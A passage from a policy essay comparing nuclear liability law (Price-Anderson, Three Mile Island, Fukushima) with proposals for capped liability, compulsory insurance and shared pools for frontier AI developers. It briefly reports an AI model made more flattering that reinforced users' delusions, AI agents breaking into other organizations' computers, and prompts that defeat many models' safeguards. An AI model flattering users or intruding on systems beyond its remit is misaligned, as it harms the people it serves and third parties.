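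Reactors below 100 megawatts, which include some of the new designs, are exempt from the retrospective scheme. Their operators buy between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on the reactor's size and how many people live nearby, and the government still pays the rest up to $560 million. Small reactors could therefore bring back the federal subsidy that ended for large reactors in 1982.

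### Who can be sued, and who pays

If a faulty valve made by another company caused an accident, victims could sue the valve maker, the firm that designed the plant or the operator. The operator's insurance and the retrospective premiums would cover all three. Insurers call this economic channelling, because the law makes the same funds pay claims even when a company other than the operator is liable.

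Most other countries with nuclear liability laws follow treaties that use legal channelling. Under those treaties, victims can claim only from the operator, which is strictly liable. The United States is a party to one such treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, but the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) explains that the treaty has a clause to accommodate American law.

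Channelling means victims do not have to work out which of a dozen companies caused the accident, or whether that company can pay. It also makes insurance cheaper to supply. If every valve maker bought its own policy, the same insurers might have to pay several times for one accident, so they would offer each company less cover. The disadvantage is that a valve maker has little to fear from victims' claims, so its reasons to make a good valve have to come from its customers and from safety rules.

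### Why this is not a strict liability law

Under the Price-Anderson Act, a claim rests on the law of the state where the accident happened, unless that law conflicts with the Act. The Act does not itself make operators strictly liable, though people often describe it as a bargain in which operators accepted strict liability in exchange for a cap.

Arceneaux and colleagues say that almost all states now apply strict liability to nuclear accidents. But most federal courts have followed a 1995 ruling from the Three Mile Island litigation, which makes the federal limits on radiation doses the standard of care. In those courts, a neighbor who blames a plant for her cancer must show that it exposed people to more radiation than the limits allow. This is unusual, because American companies can normally be sued even if they complied with safety rules. A few courts have applied stricter standards.

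The Act comes close to strict liability only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". If the NRC declares one, the operator and its insurers can no longer argue that they were not at fault or that the victim was partly to blame. They also cannot argue that the victim sued too late, provided the suit comes within three years of when the victim could have discovered the injury and its cause. Victims still have to prove their losses and show that the accident caused them.

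The NRC can make this declaration only if it finds both that a substantial amount of radiation left the site and that it caused, or probably will cause, substantial damage. A projected whole-body dose of more than 20 rem to a person is one way to meet the first test. Either $5 million of damage or clear medical signs of radiation injury in five people is enough to meet the second.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted on March 28, 1979, did not meet the first test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Determination* (1980) put the highest dose anyone probably received at about 0.075 rem. Even the estimates for a hypothetical person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was strongest were well below the threshold. The Commission reached no conclusion on the second test, although insurers eventually paid far more than $5 million.

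The NRC admitted that its criteria fitted the accident badly. They assumed a sudden, large release of radiation, whereas the Three Mile Island accident wrecked a reactor and frightened people into leaving their homes but released little radiation. In 1985 the NRC proposed criteria that were easier to meet, including a threshold of 5 rem. Fifteen years later, its staff recommended dropping the proposal because Congress had meant the waiver for exceptional events (Travers, *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, 2000). Public Citizen, the campaign group behind the original request, complained that the answer had taken 21 years (*21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary*, 2000).

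The NRC appears never to have declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the waiver appears never to have taken effect. Three Mile Island is the only major accident to have led to claims under the Act, and no other American power plant has come closer to meeting the criteria. A bill that copied the waiver for AI would need a trigger that officials could apply to accidents its drafters had not foreseen.

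### What the insurers have paid

Insurers responded quickly to the accident at Three Mile Island. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, adjusters were ready to advance money for their living costs. The adjusters asked people to return any unspent money, and families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

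People who said the accident had made them ill were less successful. In 2003 a federal appeals court dismissed the cases of about 2,000 of them because they had not shown that they received a large enough dose of radiation, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. They would have had to show this even with a declaration by the NRC.

The accident cost the insurers about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to expenses such as lawyers' fees. This was about half of the $140 million of private insurance then in force at the plant. No accident has ever used up the first layer, so reactor owners have never had to pay the retrospective premiums that make up the largest part of the scheme.

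From 1957 to 2018, the insurers handled claims over 243 alleged incidents and spent about $522 million, some of it on policies that the Act did not require. About $371 million went to expenses, leaving roughly $151 million for claimants. The insurers therefore spent almost $2.50 on expenses for every dollar of compensation, compared with the dollar or more that Shavell cites for the liability system in general. Ten class actions account for $291 million of the expenses.

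The insurers say the spending exposed claims with no scientific basis. That is plausible for claims by neighbors of a plant that released very little radiation. But a cancer caused by radiation usually looks like any other cancer, so some people with valid claims would also fail to prove them. The payment figures don't show how many of the unsuccessful claims were valid.

Cleaning up the damaged reactor took 12 years and cost about $973 million. None of that money came from the liability insurance, because the Price-Anderson Act covers harm to the public, not damage to the operator's own site. The NRC now requires operators to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate property insurance for each site, to pay for making a reactor safe and cleaning it up.

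### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners do not have to insure against damage above it. Supporters reply that the scheme has cost taxpayers almost nothing. Both can be right, because a free guarantee benefits owners even if none of them has used it.

Estimates of the liability cap's annual subsidy per reactor vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell, in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990), put it at about $60 million before 1982 and about $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and cut the post-1988 figure to about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office, in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, estimated about $600,000, or less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

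The cap explains some of the difference. It rose from $560 million in the early 1980s to about $7 billion in 1988 and over $10 billion after 2005, so the part of an accident that nobody had insured became smaller. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how likely a very large accident is. Suppose the worst accident would cost $200 billion. With today's cap, about $184 billion of that would be uncovered, and the expected uncovered loss would be:

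| Yearly chance of the accident at one reactor | Expected uncovered loss per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $18.4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.84 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $184,000 |

These rows span nearly the whole range of published estimates, and there have been too few accidents to tell which row is right. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of reactor core damage at 5% over ten years. If that figure covers the whole American fleet, it is about 1 in 19,000 per reactor per year. But most core damage would not cause a $200 billion disaster, as Three Mile Island showed, so which row is right depends on the fraction that would.

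Dubin and Rothwell tried to get around this by using private insurance premiums to infer how insurers saw the risk, then extending the result to larger accidents. But the premiums contain too little information for this method. Arceneaux and colleagues report that underwriters rely mainly on judgment because they have so few losses to study. The insurers also refund much of what they charge. They set aside about three-quarters of each premium for claims, hold it for ten years and then return what the industry's record allows. In 2018 they returned 92% of what they had set aside in 2008.

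The estimates also leave out two factors with opposite effects. An insurer would charge more than the expected loss to cover a $200 billion accident, because it would have to keep a great deal of capital available. Even without the Act's liability cap, a reactor owner could go bankrupt and avoid paying part of the cost.

### Have insurers made reactors safer?

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that sells all the private liability cover, adjusts its premiums for each plant's operating record, including radiation releases and regulatory performance. Its engineers also inspect plants and recommend improvements. But the reactor's size and location usually affect the premium most, and an owner cannot change either after building the plant. The refunds depend on the whole industry's claims, so one plant's good record has little effect on its refund.

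The premiums are also small, averaging about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor in 2025. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth $960,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour. If the NRC ordered a two-day shutdown, the owner would lose more in revenue than it pays for a year of liability insurance.

The industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), probably matters more. Reactor owners founded it in 1979, after Three Mile Island showed that an accident at one company's plant could threaten all of them. INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect and grade each site. It does not publish the grades, but it lets the companies' chief executives see how they compare. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the owners' mutual insurer for the plants themselves, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.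 The clearest link between insurance and safety is therefore in the insurance on the owners' own property, which the Price-Anderson Act does not cover.

Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and concluded that pressure from fellow executives had changed how companies ran their plants. One of his cases is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose management INPO had criticized privately for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the company, whose top executives soon left.

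Peach Bottom is evidence that peer pressure can influence people whom an inspector cannot, but also that it may fail until a regulator acts. Rees thought that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC's backing. An executive who ignored INPO risked drawing the attention of the NRC, which could close the plant.

John Gudgel's 2022 dissertation compares nuclear power with cybersecurity in health care and treats nuclear insurers as private regulators. A case study like this can show that insurers inspect plants and attach conditions to their coverage, but showing how many accidents they prevented is much harder. American plants had far fewer unplanned shutdowns at the end of the 1980s than at the start. However, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations began its inspections at about the same time as federal rules on training, equipment and emergency planning became stricter. Every plant was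 subject to both, so there are no insured plants without federal inspectors to use as a comparison.

The insurers did maintain a stable supply of cover. They raised the limit from $140 million to $160 million after Three Mile Island, and by half in 2003, even though several companies had left the pool over fears of terrorism. They could do this partly because they knew the most they might lose under the cap, and partly because federal inspectors were already checking the plants they insured.

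### Japan's unlimited liability

Japan does not cap liability. Its 1961 law makes a reactor's operator strictly liable for all the damage from an accident, and victims can claim from nobody else. The operator must arrange ¥120 billion (about $1.1 billion) of cover for each site and pay anything beyond that from its own assets.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japanese law excuses an operator from liability after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government refused to excuse the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Private nuclear insurance did not cover earthquakes or tsunamis, so the state paid the first ¥120 billion of compensation under a separate agreement, and paying the rest would have bankrupted TEPCO.

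Japan's government kept TEPCO in business so that it could go on paying compensation. A public fund created in 2011 gives TEPCO money for this, and TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies repay it over decades without interest. In 2012 the fund also put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO in exchange for majority control. Taxpayers cover the interest, and electricity customers across the country pay some of the cost through their bills.

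In December 2023 the government raised its estimate of the total cost to ¥23.4 trillion, or about $160 billion at the time:

| Cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Compensation to victims | ¥9.2 trillion |
| Decontamination of land | ¥4.0 trillion |
| Storage of contaminated soil | ¥2.2 trillion |
| Dismantling the reactors | ¥8.0 trillion |

The first three items are closest to what the Price-Anderson Act covers. They total ¥15.4 trillion, or about $107 billion, which is more than six times the American cap. The Congressional Research Service suggests that releases from three reactors at one site might count as three accidents, which would raise the limit to $47.8 billion. Even then, more than half of the cost would be above the limit, and its payment would depend on Congress.

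Victims in Japan had a legal right to full compensation, which American victims would not have, but they too depended on the state to make sure they were paid. Japan also had to create its industry-wide fund in the months after the disaster, while tens of thousands of evacuees waited for money. American reactor owners have already agreed to contribute set shares after an accident, although these would have covered only about 15% of Fukushima's off-site costs if the three meltdowns had counted as one accident.

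Unlimited liability also did not make TEPCO careful enough. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the site, far above the plant's defenses. The company asked for further study and had not built a higher wall when the tsunami struck in 2011.

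## Capped liability and compulsory insurance for AI developers

Like TEPCO after Fukushima, a frontier AI developer could owe more than it can pay. A company that could never pay for a catastrophe has too little financial reason to prevent one. Several proposals would therefore require developers to carry insurance, often in exchange for a cap on their liability.

### Why a developer might choose the cheapest precautions

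Ramakrishnan illustrates this judgment-proof problem with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose a safety program costing $10 million, $50 million or $200 million, which leaves a 1%, 0.5% or 0.1% chance of the catastrophe. Under strict liability the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so with the cheapest program it expects to pay 1% of that, or $50 million, plus the $10 million for the program. The same sum for each program gives:

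| Safety program | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The $200 million program is the best for society and the worst for the developer, which will choose the cheapest.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such a developer better reason to take care, because good precautions can free it from liability altogether. In his example, if a court would accept the $50 million program as reasonable care, the developer spends $50 million and owes nothing, rather than facing an expected cost of $60 million with the cheapest program. But the $200 million program would not be worthwhile even if it guaranteed immunity, because it costs $190 million more than the cheapest program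 and avoids only $50 million in expected damages.

By the usual economic test, reasonable care means the $200 million program, because its total cost is lowest. But the developer would choose the cheapest program if a court required that level of care, and the middle one if the court set the standard too low.

The developer also has to guess what a jury will accept. In Ramakrishnan's example, the middle program is worth buying only if it gives the developer more than a 60% chance of escaping liability. This is a problem for his own malfunction rule, which treats a model's bad behavior as evidence of carelessness. He accepts that the rule would leave the developer only a small chance of escape, so the program in his example would not be worth buying.

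Negligence does have an advantage that the figures don't capture. A company's lawyer can tell its directors that following the industry's best practice offers some protection from ruin, an argument the lawyer can't make under strict liability.

### What compulsory insurance would add

Suppose that the law makes the developer buy $15.5 billion of insurance, about what the Price-Anderson Act provides before its surcharge, and caps liability at the same figure. Suppose also that the insurer knows the risk and charges exactly the payout it expects. With the cheapest safety program, the premium is 1% of $15.5 billion, or $155 million. With the middle one it is half that. The developer's total cost becomes:

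| Safety program | With $15.5 billion of cover | With $40 billion of cover |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $165 million | $410 million |
| $50 million | $127.5 million | $250 million |
| $200 million | $215.5 million | $240 million |

With cover of $15.5 billion, the middle program is the cheapest choice for the developer. The best program costs another $150 million and cuts the chance of catastrophe by a further 0.4 percentage points, so the developer will choose it only if 0.4% of the cover is more than $150 million, which requires cover above $37.5 billion.

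Private insurers probably cannot supply that much. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage, by combining several policies. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, has no obvious reason to underestimate the market. Private insurance could therefore move the developer in this example to the middle program, but not to the best one.

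### Developers worth more than a trillion dollars

Some frontier developers are much larger than one with $5 billion in assets. In mid-2025, Trout put the market values of Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the low trillions of dollars, and thought it extremely unlikely that a sudden $20 billion liability would leave any of them unable to pay. The same liability could have bankrupted many AI startups.

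In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer that could pay the whole $200 billion would face the same costs as society, and would choose the best program without any insurance. Any developer with more than $37.5 billion to lose would make the same choice.

But a company's market value is what investors expect it to earn, and a catastrophe could wipe out much of that in a day. A high valuation is therefore more useful for deterrence than for compensation. Shareholders with over $1 trillion at stake have a strong reason to avoid bankruptcy, but victims can't collect from shares that have become worthless. According to Trout, the four companies also had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars each, which could pay for a lot of damage. A startup whose value lies mostly in its software and staff would have much less to sell.

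The problem also recurs with larger accidents. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer can release a model in a way that carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion. The riskier release adds $40 billion to the expected harm. A developer worth less than $1 trillion would lose everything in either accident, so it chooses the more profitable release. A developer worth $2 trillion would bear only $10 billion of the increase, so it could still find the riskier release worthwhile.

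However, other pressures may cause more carelessness than inability to pay does. Trout reached this conclusion after expecting the opposite. Developers are racing for customers, much of the benefit of safety research goes to rivals, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover an accident.

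### Proposals to cap, insure and share the cost

In a resolution of October 2020, the European Parliament proposed capped strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. Operators would have had to carry insurance and pay for harm without proof of fault. But they would have owed at most €2 million for all the deaths and injuries from one operation of a system, and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. If a failure killed 50 people, their families would have shared €2 million, or €40,000 per death. Insurers could easily have covered such sums, but an operator would have owed no more for 500 deaths than for 50. The Commission left strict liability out of the directive it proposed in 2022 and later withdrew.

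Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, aims at much larger accidents and takes nuclear power as the precedent. The proposal has four parts:

- **Strict.** Frontier developers would pay for "Critical AI Occurrences" whether or not they had been careless.
- **Exclusive.** Victims could claim only from the developer, so insurers would not have to cover several companies for the same accident.
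- **Capped.** The law would set the limit well above what developers could be expected to pay from their own assets.
- **Insured.** Every developer would have to carry insurance for this liability.

A Critical AI Occurrence is an event that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, so the definition includes near misses, which the Future of Life Institute's model bill leaves out. Trout suggests criteria, such as a sum of money, a type of technical failure or damage to critical infrastructure, but does not choose among them. The choice matters because the comparable nuclear trigger appears never to have applied to an accident.

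Trout gives a second reason for making insurance compulsory. The companies that move fastest are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger, which economists call a winner's curse. A premium would make them pay according to the insurer's estimate of the danger instead of their own.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, sketch a coverage plan that resembles the three tiers of nuclear insurance, with commercial insurers paying first, the industry next and the government last. For the industry's share they favor a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Catastrophe bonds could add to it. Investors in these bonds earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds are expensive because the full payout has to sit in a trust from the start, and they supply only about 0.5% of cover in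 the cyber insurance market. Henson, who would treat some AI as abnormally dangerous, also proposes government-backed insurance.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a way to spread the cost other than insurance. If the responsible developer could not pay in full, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. The proposal is based on the state guaranty system for insurance, in which surviving insurers help to pay the claims of one that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, estimated by a formula that might include computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

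Friedman would prefer that other developers pay only once the responsible developer has run out of money, which leaves it as much reason to take care as it has today. He would allow exceptions, because bankruptcy might pass a powerful model to a less careful owner. In those cases, the other developers' payments could be loans that the responsible developer had to repay.

American terrorism insurance offers a different model, in which the government shares the largest losses so that private insurers will keep selling cover. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, and lives and property accounted for only about $56 billion of that. Insurers then withdrew from terrorism risk, so builders and airlines could not get the cover that their lenders required. Trout and colleagues report that the federal program brought insurers back, but they call it a straight subsidy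 and cite evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking. The program's yearly modeling exercise is still worth copying. A federal office gives insurers a particular attack to model, and it could choose one carried out with AI.

### What insurers covered in 2026

Most of these proposals need insurers who are willing to cover AI, but in 2026 many insurers were reducing their exposure to it. Until then, they had covered much of the risk unintentionally, because a general liability policy that never mentions AI may still require the insurer to pay when an AI agent causes harm. Insurers call this silent coverage, and Trout and colleagues estimate that it made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March.

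Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use a standard clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The clause applies to any trained model that can create "content or responses", so it applies equally to a chatbot and an agent that moves money. Large insurers such as W. R. Berkley have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the forms submitted.

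Some companies now sell insurance policies written for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI dangers with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found that different insurers focus on different dangers. Since 2018, for example, Munich Re has insured customers against models that become less accurate as the world changes, while Coalition emphasizes deepfakes. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements rather than the wording of their contracts, so it probably overstates how much they would pay.

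The new policies are also small. The largest offer up to $50 million, a tenth of the private insurance that a US reactor must carry and about 0.3% of the $15.5 billion in the example above. Trout considers it almost certain that ordinary policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and critical infrastructure failure, so they would not fill the gap. Trout and colleagues believe that cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers work together, but mainly for businesses that use AI.

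### Can insurers price an AI catastrophe?

Compulsory insurance worked in the example because the premium fell when the developer became safer. The middle program costs $40 million more than the cheapest, so the developer will choose it only if the insurer cuts the premium by more than $40 million. To do that, the insurer has to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk.

Insurers who spoke to Trout suggested they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk for a premium of 6% to 10% of the sum insured. Cyber policies typically cost between 0.05% and 0.5%. At 8%, cover of $15.5 billion would cost $1.24 billion. If every developer paid that much regardless of its safety measures, the cheapest safety program would again be its best choice. Insurance would then compensate victims without making developers more careful.

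Insurers usually enter a new market with small policies, record the claims and adjust their prices, but they can't learn about catastrophes that way. Trout and colleagues add that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so even a good record of small claims soon describes systems that companies no longer use. They propose pricing policies partly on tests of the system itself, including deliberate attempts to break it.

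Such tests can show that a customer-service agent leaks personal data, but estimating the chance that a frontier model causes a catastrophe is much harder. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and an insurer would start with less expertise than METR.

Trout reviewed how insurers had priced four kinds of catastrophe and found that they did fairly well when they knew a danger existed, even if they knew little about its size. Life insurers, for example, had planned for pandemics, but companies that insured businesses against interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. People have described many possible AI catastrophes in detail, so insurers can at least put some price on those, though pricing will be least reliable for an accident that nobody has thought of.

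Legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the history of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Trout largely accepts this, but replies that insurers can still refuse to cover a developer that lacks a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do with customers who protect accounts only with a password. Trout adds that even a crude premium based on company size would rise as the developer expanded, which should discourage some risky releases. Both points are reasonable, but refusing coverage works only for safeguards already shown to be effective.

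### Would insurers make developers safer?

Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem called moral hazard. Trout asks when an insurer's inspections, conditions and research outweigh this effect.

Pollution insurance provides some of the best evidence on whether insurance reduces harm. Studies of frequent, small releases found that insured companies sometimes polluted more, or at best slightly less. Studies of rare, serious accidents, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, found that insurance reduced harm. An insurer has more reason to inspect a site when a single claim could be very large. Mutual insurers also seem to prevent losses better than insurers owned by outside shareholders, because their members gain from one another's safety.

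On this basis Trout compares two possible laws. The first would require many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover against a wide range of harms. Insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and spend little on any one customer. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would change nothing. Such a law could easily be mistaken for a safety measure while doing almost nothing to reduce risk.

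The second law, which Trout prefers, applies only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophes. Each developer must buy at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong outside insurer, and the policy can't exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Since no ordinary insurer would sell such a policy, the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government would force insurers to create a joint pool, and the developers would pay more.

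Two billion dollars of cover is too little to influence developers through price alone. If Ramakrishnan's developer had that much cover on top of its own $5 billion, the cheapest program would cost it $80 million and the middle one $85 million, so it would still choose the cheapest. Trout places more hope in creating an institution whose only job is to understand and reduce these risks. That is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from nuclear power, where federal inspectors were tightening their own rules at the same time.

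Under negligence, courts in practice compare a company with the rest of its industry. Trout points out that a single insurer covering every developer might therefore prefer to keep industry standards low, since a safety breakthrough by one developer would make all the others look careless. Strict liability removes this reason to keep standards low. It also removes developers' chance to escape liability by taking care, which Ramakrishnan values as an incentive, so compulsory insurance with premiums that reflect safety has to replace that incentive.

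An insurer may also save money by helping its customers avoid claims rather than accidents. Trout and colleagues, who include several people from the insurance industry, acknowledge that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information. They want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, because developers will not voluntarily report near misses that could embarrass them.

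### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurers rely on accidents being independent. If they cover 10,000 houses in different towns, a few will burn down each year and the other owners' premiums will pay for them. AI accidents are not independent in this way, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind over 80% of business deployments. A fault in one model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week.

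A change to an AI model can spread quickly. In 2025, OpenAI made a model more flattering, and it began to reinforce some users' delusions. The company reversed the update about a week later. Leung and colleagues regard dependence on a few models as the one truly new insurance problem that AI creates. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

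The danger from a shared weakness may be smaller than market shares suggest. Trout and colleagues note that each provider runs several different models and that most companies building on them keep a rival's model as a backup. Developers also repair faults quickly, and no shared weakness has yet caused a major loss. However, backups help much less when a model keeps working but gives harmful answers than when it stops working.

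Insurers now protect themselves by excluding faults in the underlying model from their customers' policies. A hospital might have cover if it set up a chatbot badly, but not if the model itself produced a made-up dose. It may be impossible to tell which happened without detailed records. Exclusive liability would help because it would send claims from a catastrophic model failure to the developer's policy, where the insurer would face one policy limit instead of thousands.

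That does not help if several developers fail together. Researchers have found prompts that defeat the safeguards of many models, and a criminal could use one against all of them at once. A mutual of frontier developers would then face claims from several members while relying on those same members to fund the payouts.

### Six developers in place of 95 reactors

The Price-Anderson Act raises most of its money by charging owners up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors after an accident. To raise $15 billion from six AI developers, a retrospective premium would have to be

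$15 billion ÷ 6 = $2.5 billion each.

If the developer that caused the accident went bankrupt first, the other five would owe $3 billion each. An owner of 20 reactors could already owe $3.16 billion, so these sums are not extraordinary for one company. Equal shares would, however, favor the largest companies. A $2.5 billion share would be about 0.13% of the value of a company worth $2 trillion, while a developer like France's Mistral, which Trout valued at about $6 billion in mid-2025, would find it much harder to pay.

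The larger weakness is that the members' finances rise and fall together. A reactor owner can keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere, unless regulators close its plants too. After an AI catastrophe, investors might sell the shares of every developer just as the developers had to pay for the damage. Trout and colleagues worry about this in a market where AI companies account for about three-quarters of the gains in large American stocks since late 2022. A pool would be safer if its members paid in cash beforehand, though setting that money aside is expensive for companies spending heavily on data centers.

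Sharing the cost does give developers a strong reason to watch their rivals. If Ramakrishnan's developer caused the $200 billion catastrophe, it would pay $5 billion and five others would cover the remaining $195 billion, or $39 billion each. Each of the five faces an expected loss of $390 million while the developer uses the cheapest safety program, but only $39 million if it switches to the best one. The switch would cost the developer $145 million, net of the reduction in its own expected loss, so its rivals would gain even if they paid for it.

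Developers in an insurance pool would need to know what the other members were doing. Nuclear companies let engineers from other plants inspect theirs, and seldom lost customers to one another as a result. An AI developer that gave rivals the same access could reveal its most valuable secrets. Friedman suggests agreements on outside audits, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. An independent inspector working for the pool would solve much of the secrecy problem, and developers might accept this more readily than inspection by a competitor.

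Friedman says that safer companies would owe less under the formula for dividing the bill, but computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure a company's size. A careful developer would therefore owe as much as a reckless one of the same size, much as reactor owners pay the same per reactor. A pool in one country would also have no power over developers elsewhere, and victims might find it hard to collect from them.

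### Does a cap subsidize the danger?

If the law caps liability at $15.5 billion and an accident costs $200 billion, the victims bear the other $184.5 billion unless the government guarantees it. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks what would justify using public money to underwrite private technology that, unlike vaccination, doesn't clearly provide a public good.

Trout (2024) replies that bankruptcy already caps liability. If the law sets a cap well above what a developer could pay and requires the developer to insure up to that amount, the developer has more at stake and victims receive more. Trout also thinks developers have a limited number of ways to prevent a catastrophe, so a cap far above $200 billion would make them do less business without making them more careful. A lower cap would keep premiums affordable for a technology that benefits many people besides its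 makers.

This reply works for the developer with $5 billion, whose exposure would triple, but not for one that could pay $200 billion. In Ramakrishnan's example, that company would choose the best safety program under unlimited strict liability but the middle one under a $15.5 billion cap, which would make a catastrophe five times as likely. The subsidy would equal the expected harm above the cap, which is 0.5% of $184.5 billion, or about $920 million. To satisfy Trout's own condition, a cap for a company worth $2 trillion would have to be far higher than any insurer could cover.

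Lawmakers could instead require insurance and leave liability unlimited. Insurers don't need a legal cap, because the policy limit already sets their largest possible loss. Small developers would have more at stake than they do now, large ones would have at least as much, and victims could count on the insured sum. A cap would still matter if companies refused to build without one, as they did with nuclear power in the 1950s, but investors have already put enormous sums into frontier AI without one.

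The government could also charge for the risk it takes on. In a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the state insure what private insurers can't, collect fees based on each developer's risk and spend the money on research to reduce that risk. If the fee matched the expected harm above the cap, the developer in the example would bear the full cost to society and choose the best program. Weil would have courts achieve something similar by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that indicate a risk of uninsurable ones. A state insurer would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in advance, while a jury under Weil's approach would estimate it after a smaller accident, with more evidence about that model but no more experience of catastrophes.

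## The four models applied to the same accidents

An explosion at an English fuel depot in 2005 led to legal action under both the general safety duty and the major-hazard rules, and to ordinary claims for damages. No AI accident has been that large, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' computers, and those breaches show which rules would apply to an AI accident today.

### The Buncefield explosion

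The Buncefield depot, at Hemel Hempstead north of London, supplied petrol to south-east England and aviation fuel to Heathrow and Gatwick. On the evening of 10 December 2005, its supervisors began filling a tank with petrol from a pipeline. The High Court's judgment in *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (2009) describes what happened next almost minute by minute.

Soon after 3 a.m. the tank's gauge stuck at 96% full while petrol kept flowing in. Neither supervisor noticed that the reading had stopped changing, and two alarms stayed silent because they relied on the same gauge. An independent switch should then have closed the valves, but it was out of position because nobody had padlocked it after a recent test. At about 5:20 petrol began to run out of the roof vents. The vapor spread beyond the fence and exploded at 6 a.m., after some 300 tonnes of petrol had escaped.

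The explosion was probably the largest in peacetime Europe up to then. It injured 43 people, none of them seriously, and forced about 2,000 from their homes. Twenty businesses lost their premises and another 60 could not use theirs. About 16,500 people worked on the industrial estate next door, and many of them could have died if the explosion had happened on a Monday morning. Claims came to more than £750 million. HSE put the total cost above £1 billion, according to Operations Engineer's *£9.5m bill for firms behind Britain’s most costly industrial disaster*.

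In July 2010 a criminal court fined five companies. The amounts come from IEMA (2010), and the offenses from SHP and The Independent:

| Company | Its part | Offenses | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total UK | Operated the depot | Breaches of sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act; pollution | £3.6 million |
| Hertfordshire Oil Storage (HOSL) | Joint venture of Total and Chevron | Failing to prevent a major accident and limit its effects; pollution | £1.45 million |
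| British Pipeline Agency | Ran a neighboring pipeline facility | Breach of the major-hazard regulations; pollution | £300,000 |
| Motherwell Control Systems | Installed and maintained the tank gauges | Breach of the 1974 Act | £1,000 |
| TAV Engineering | Made the independent switch | Breach of the 1974 Act | £1,000 |

The fines total £5.35 million, about 0.7% of the sum claimed. The companies also paid £4.08 million in costs. Process Engineering's *Buncefield trial ends with modest fines for safety and pollution offences* quotes the judge as finding "a slackness, inefficiency and a more or less complacent attitude to safety".

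Prosecutors needed the 1974 Act to convict the two equipment firms because the major-hazard regulations bind only operators, and neither firm operated a site at Buncefield. Under the Act's general duty, a company that maintains a gauge must protect anyone a faulty gauge might endanger.

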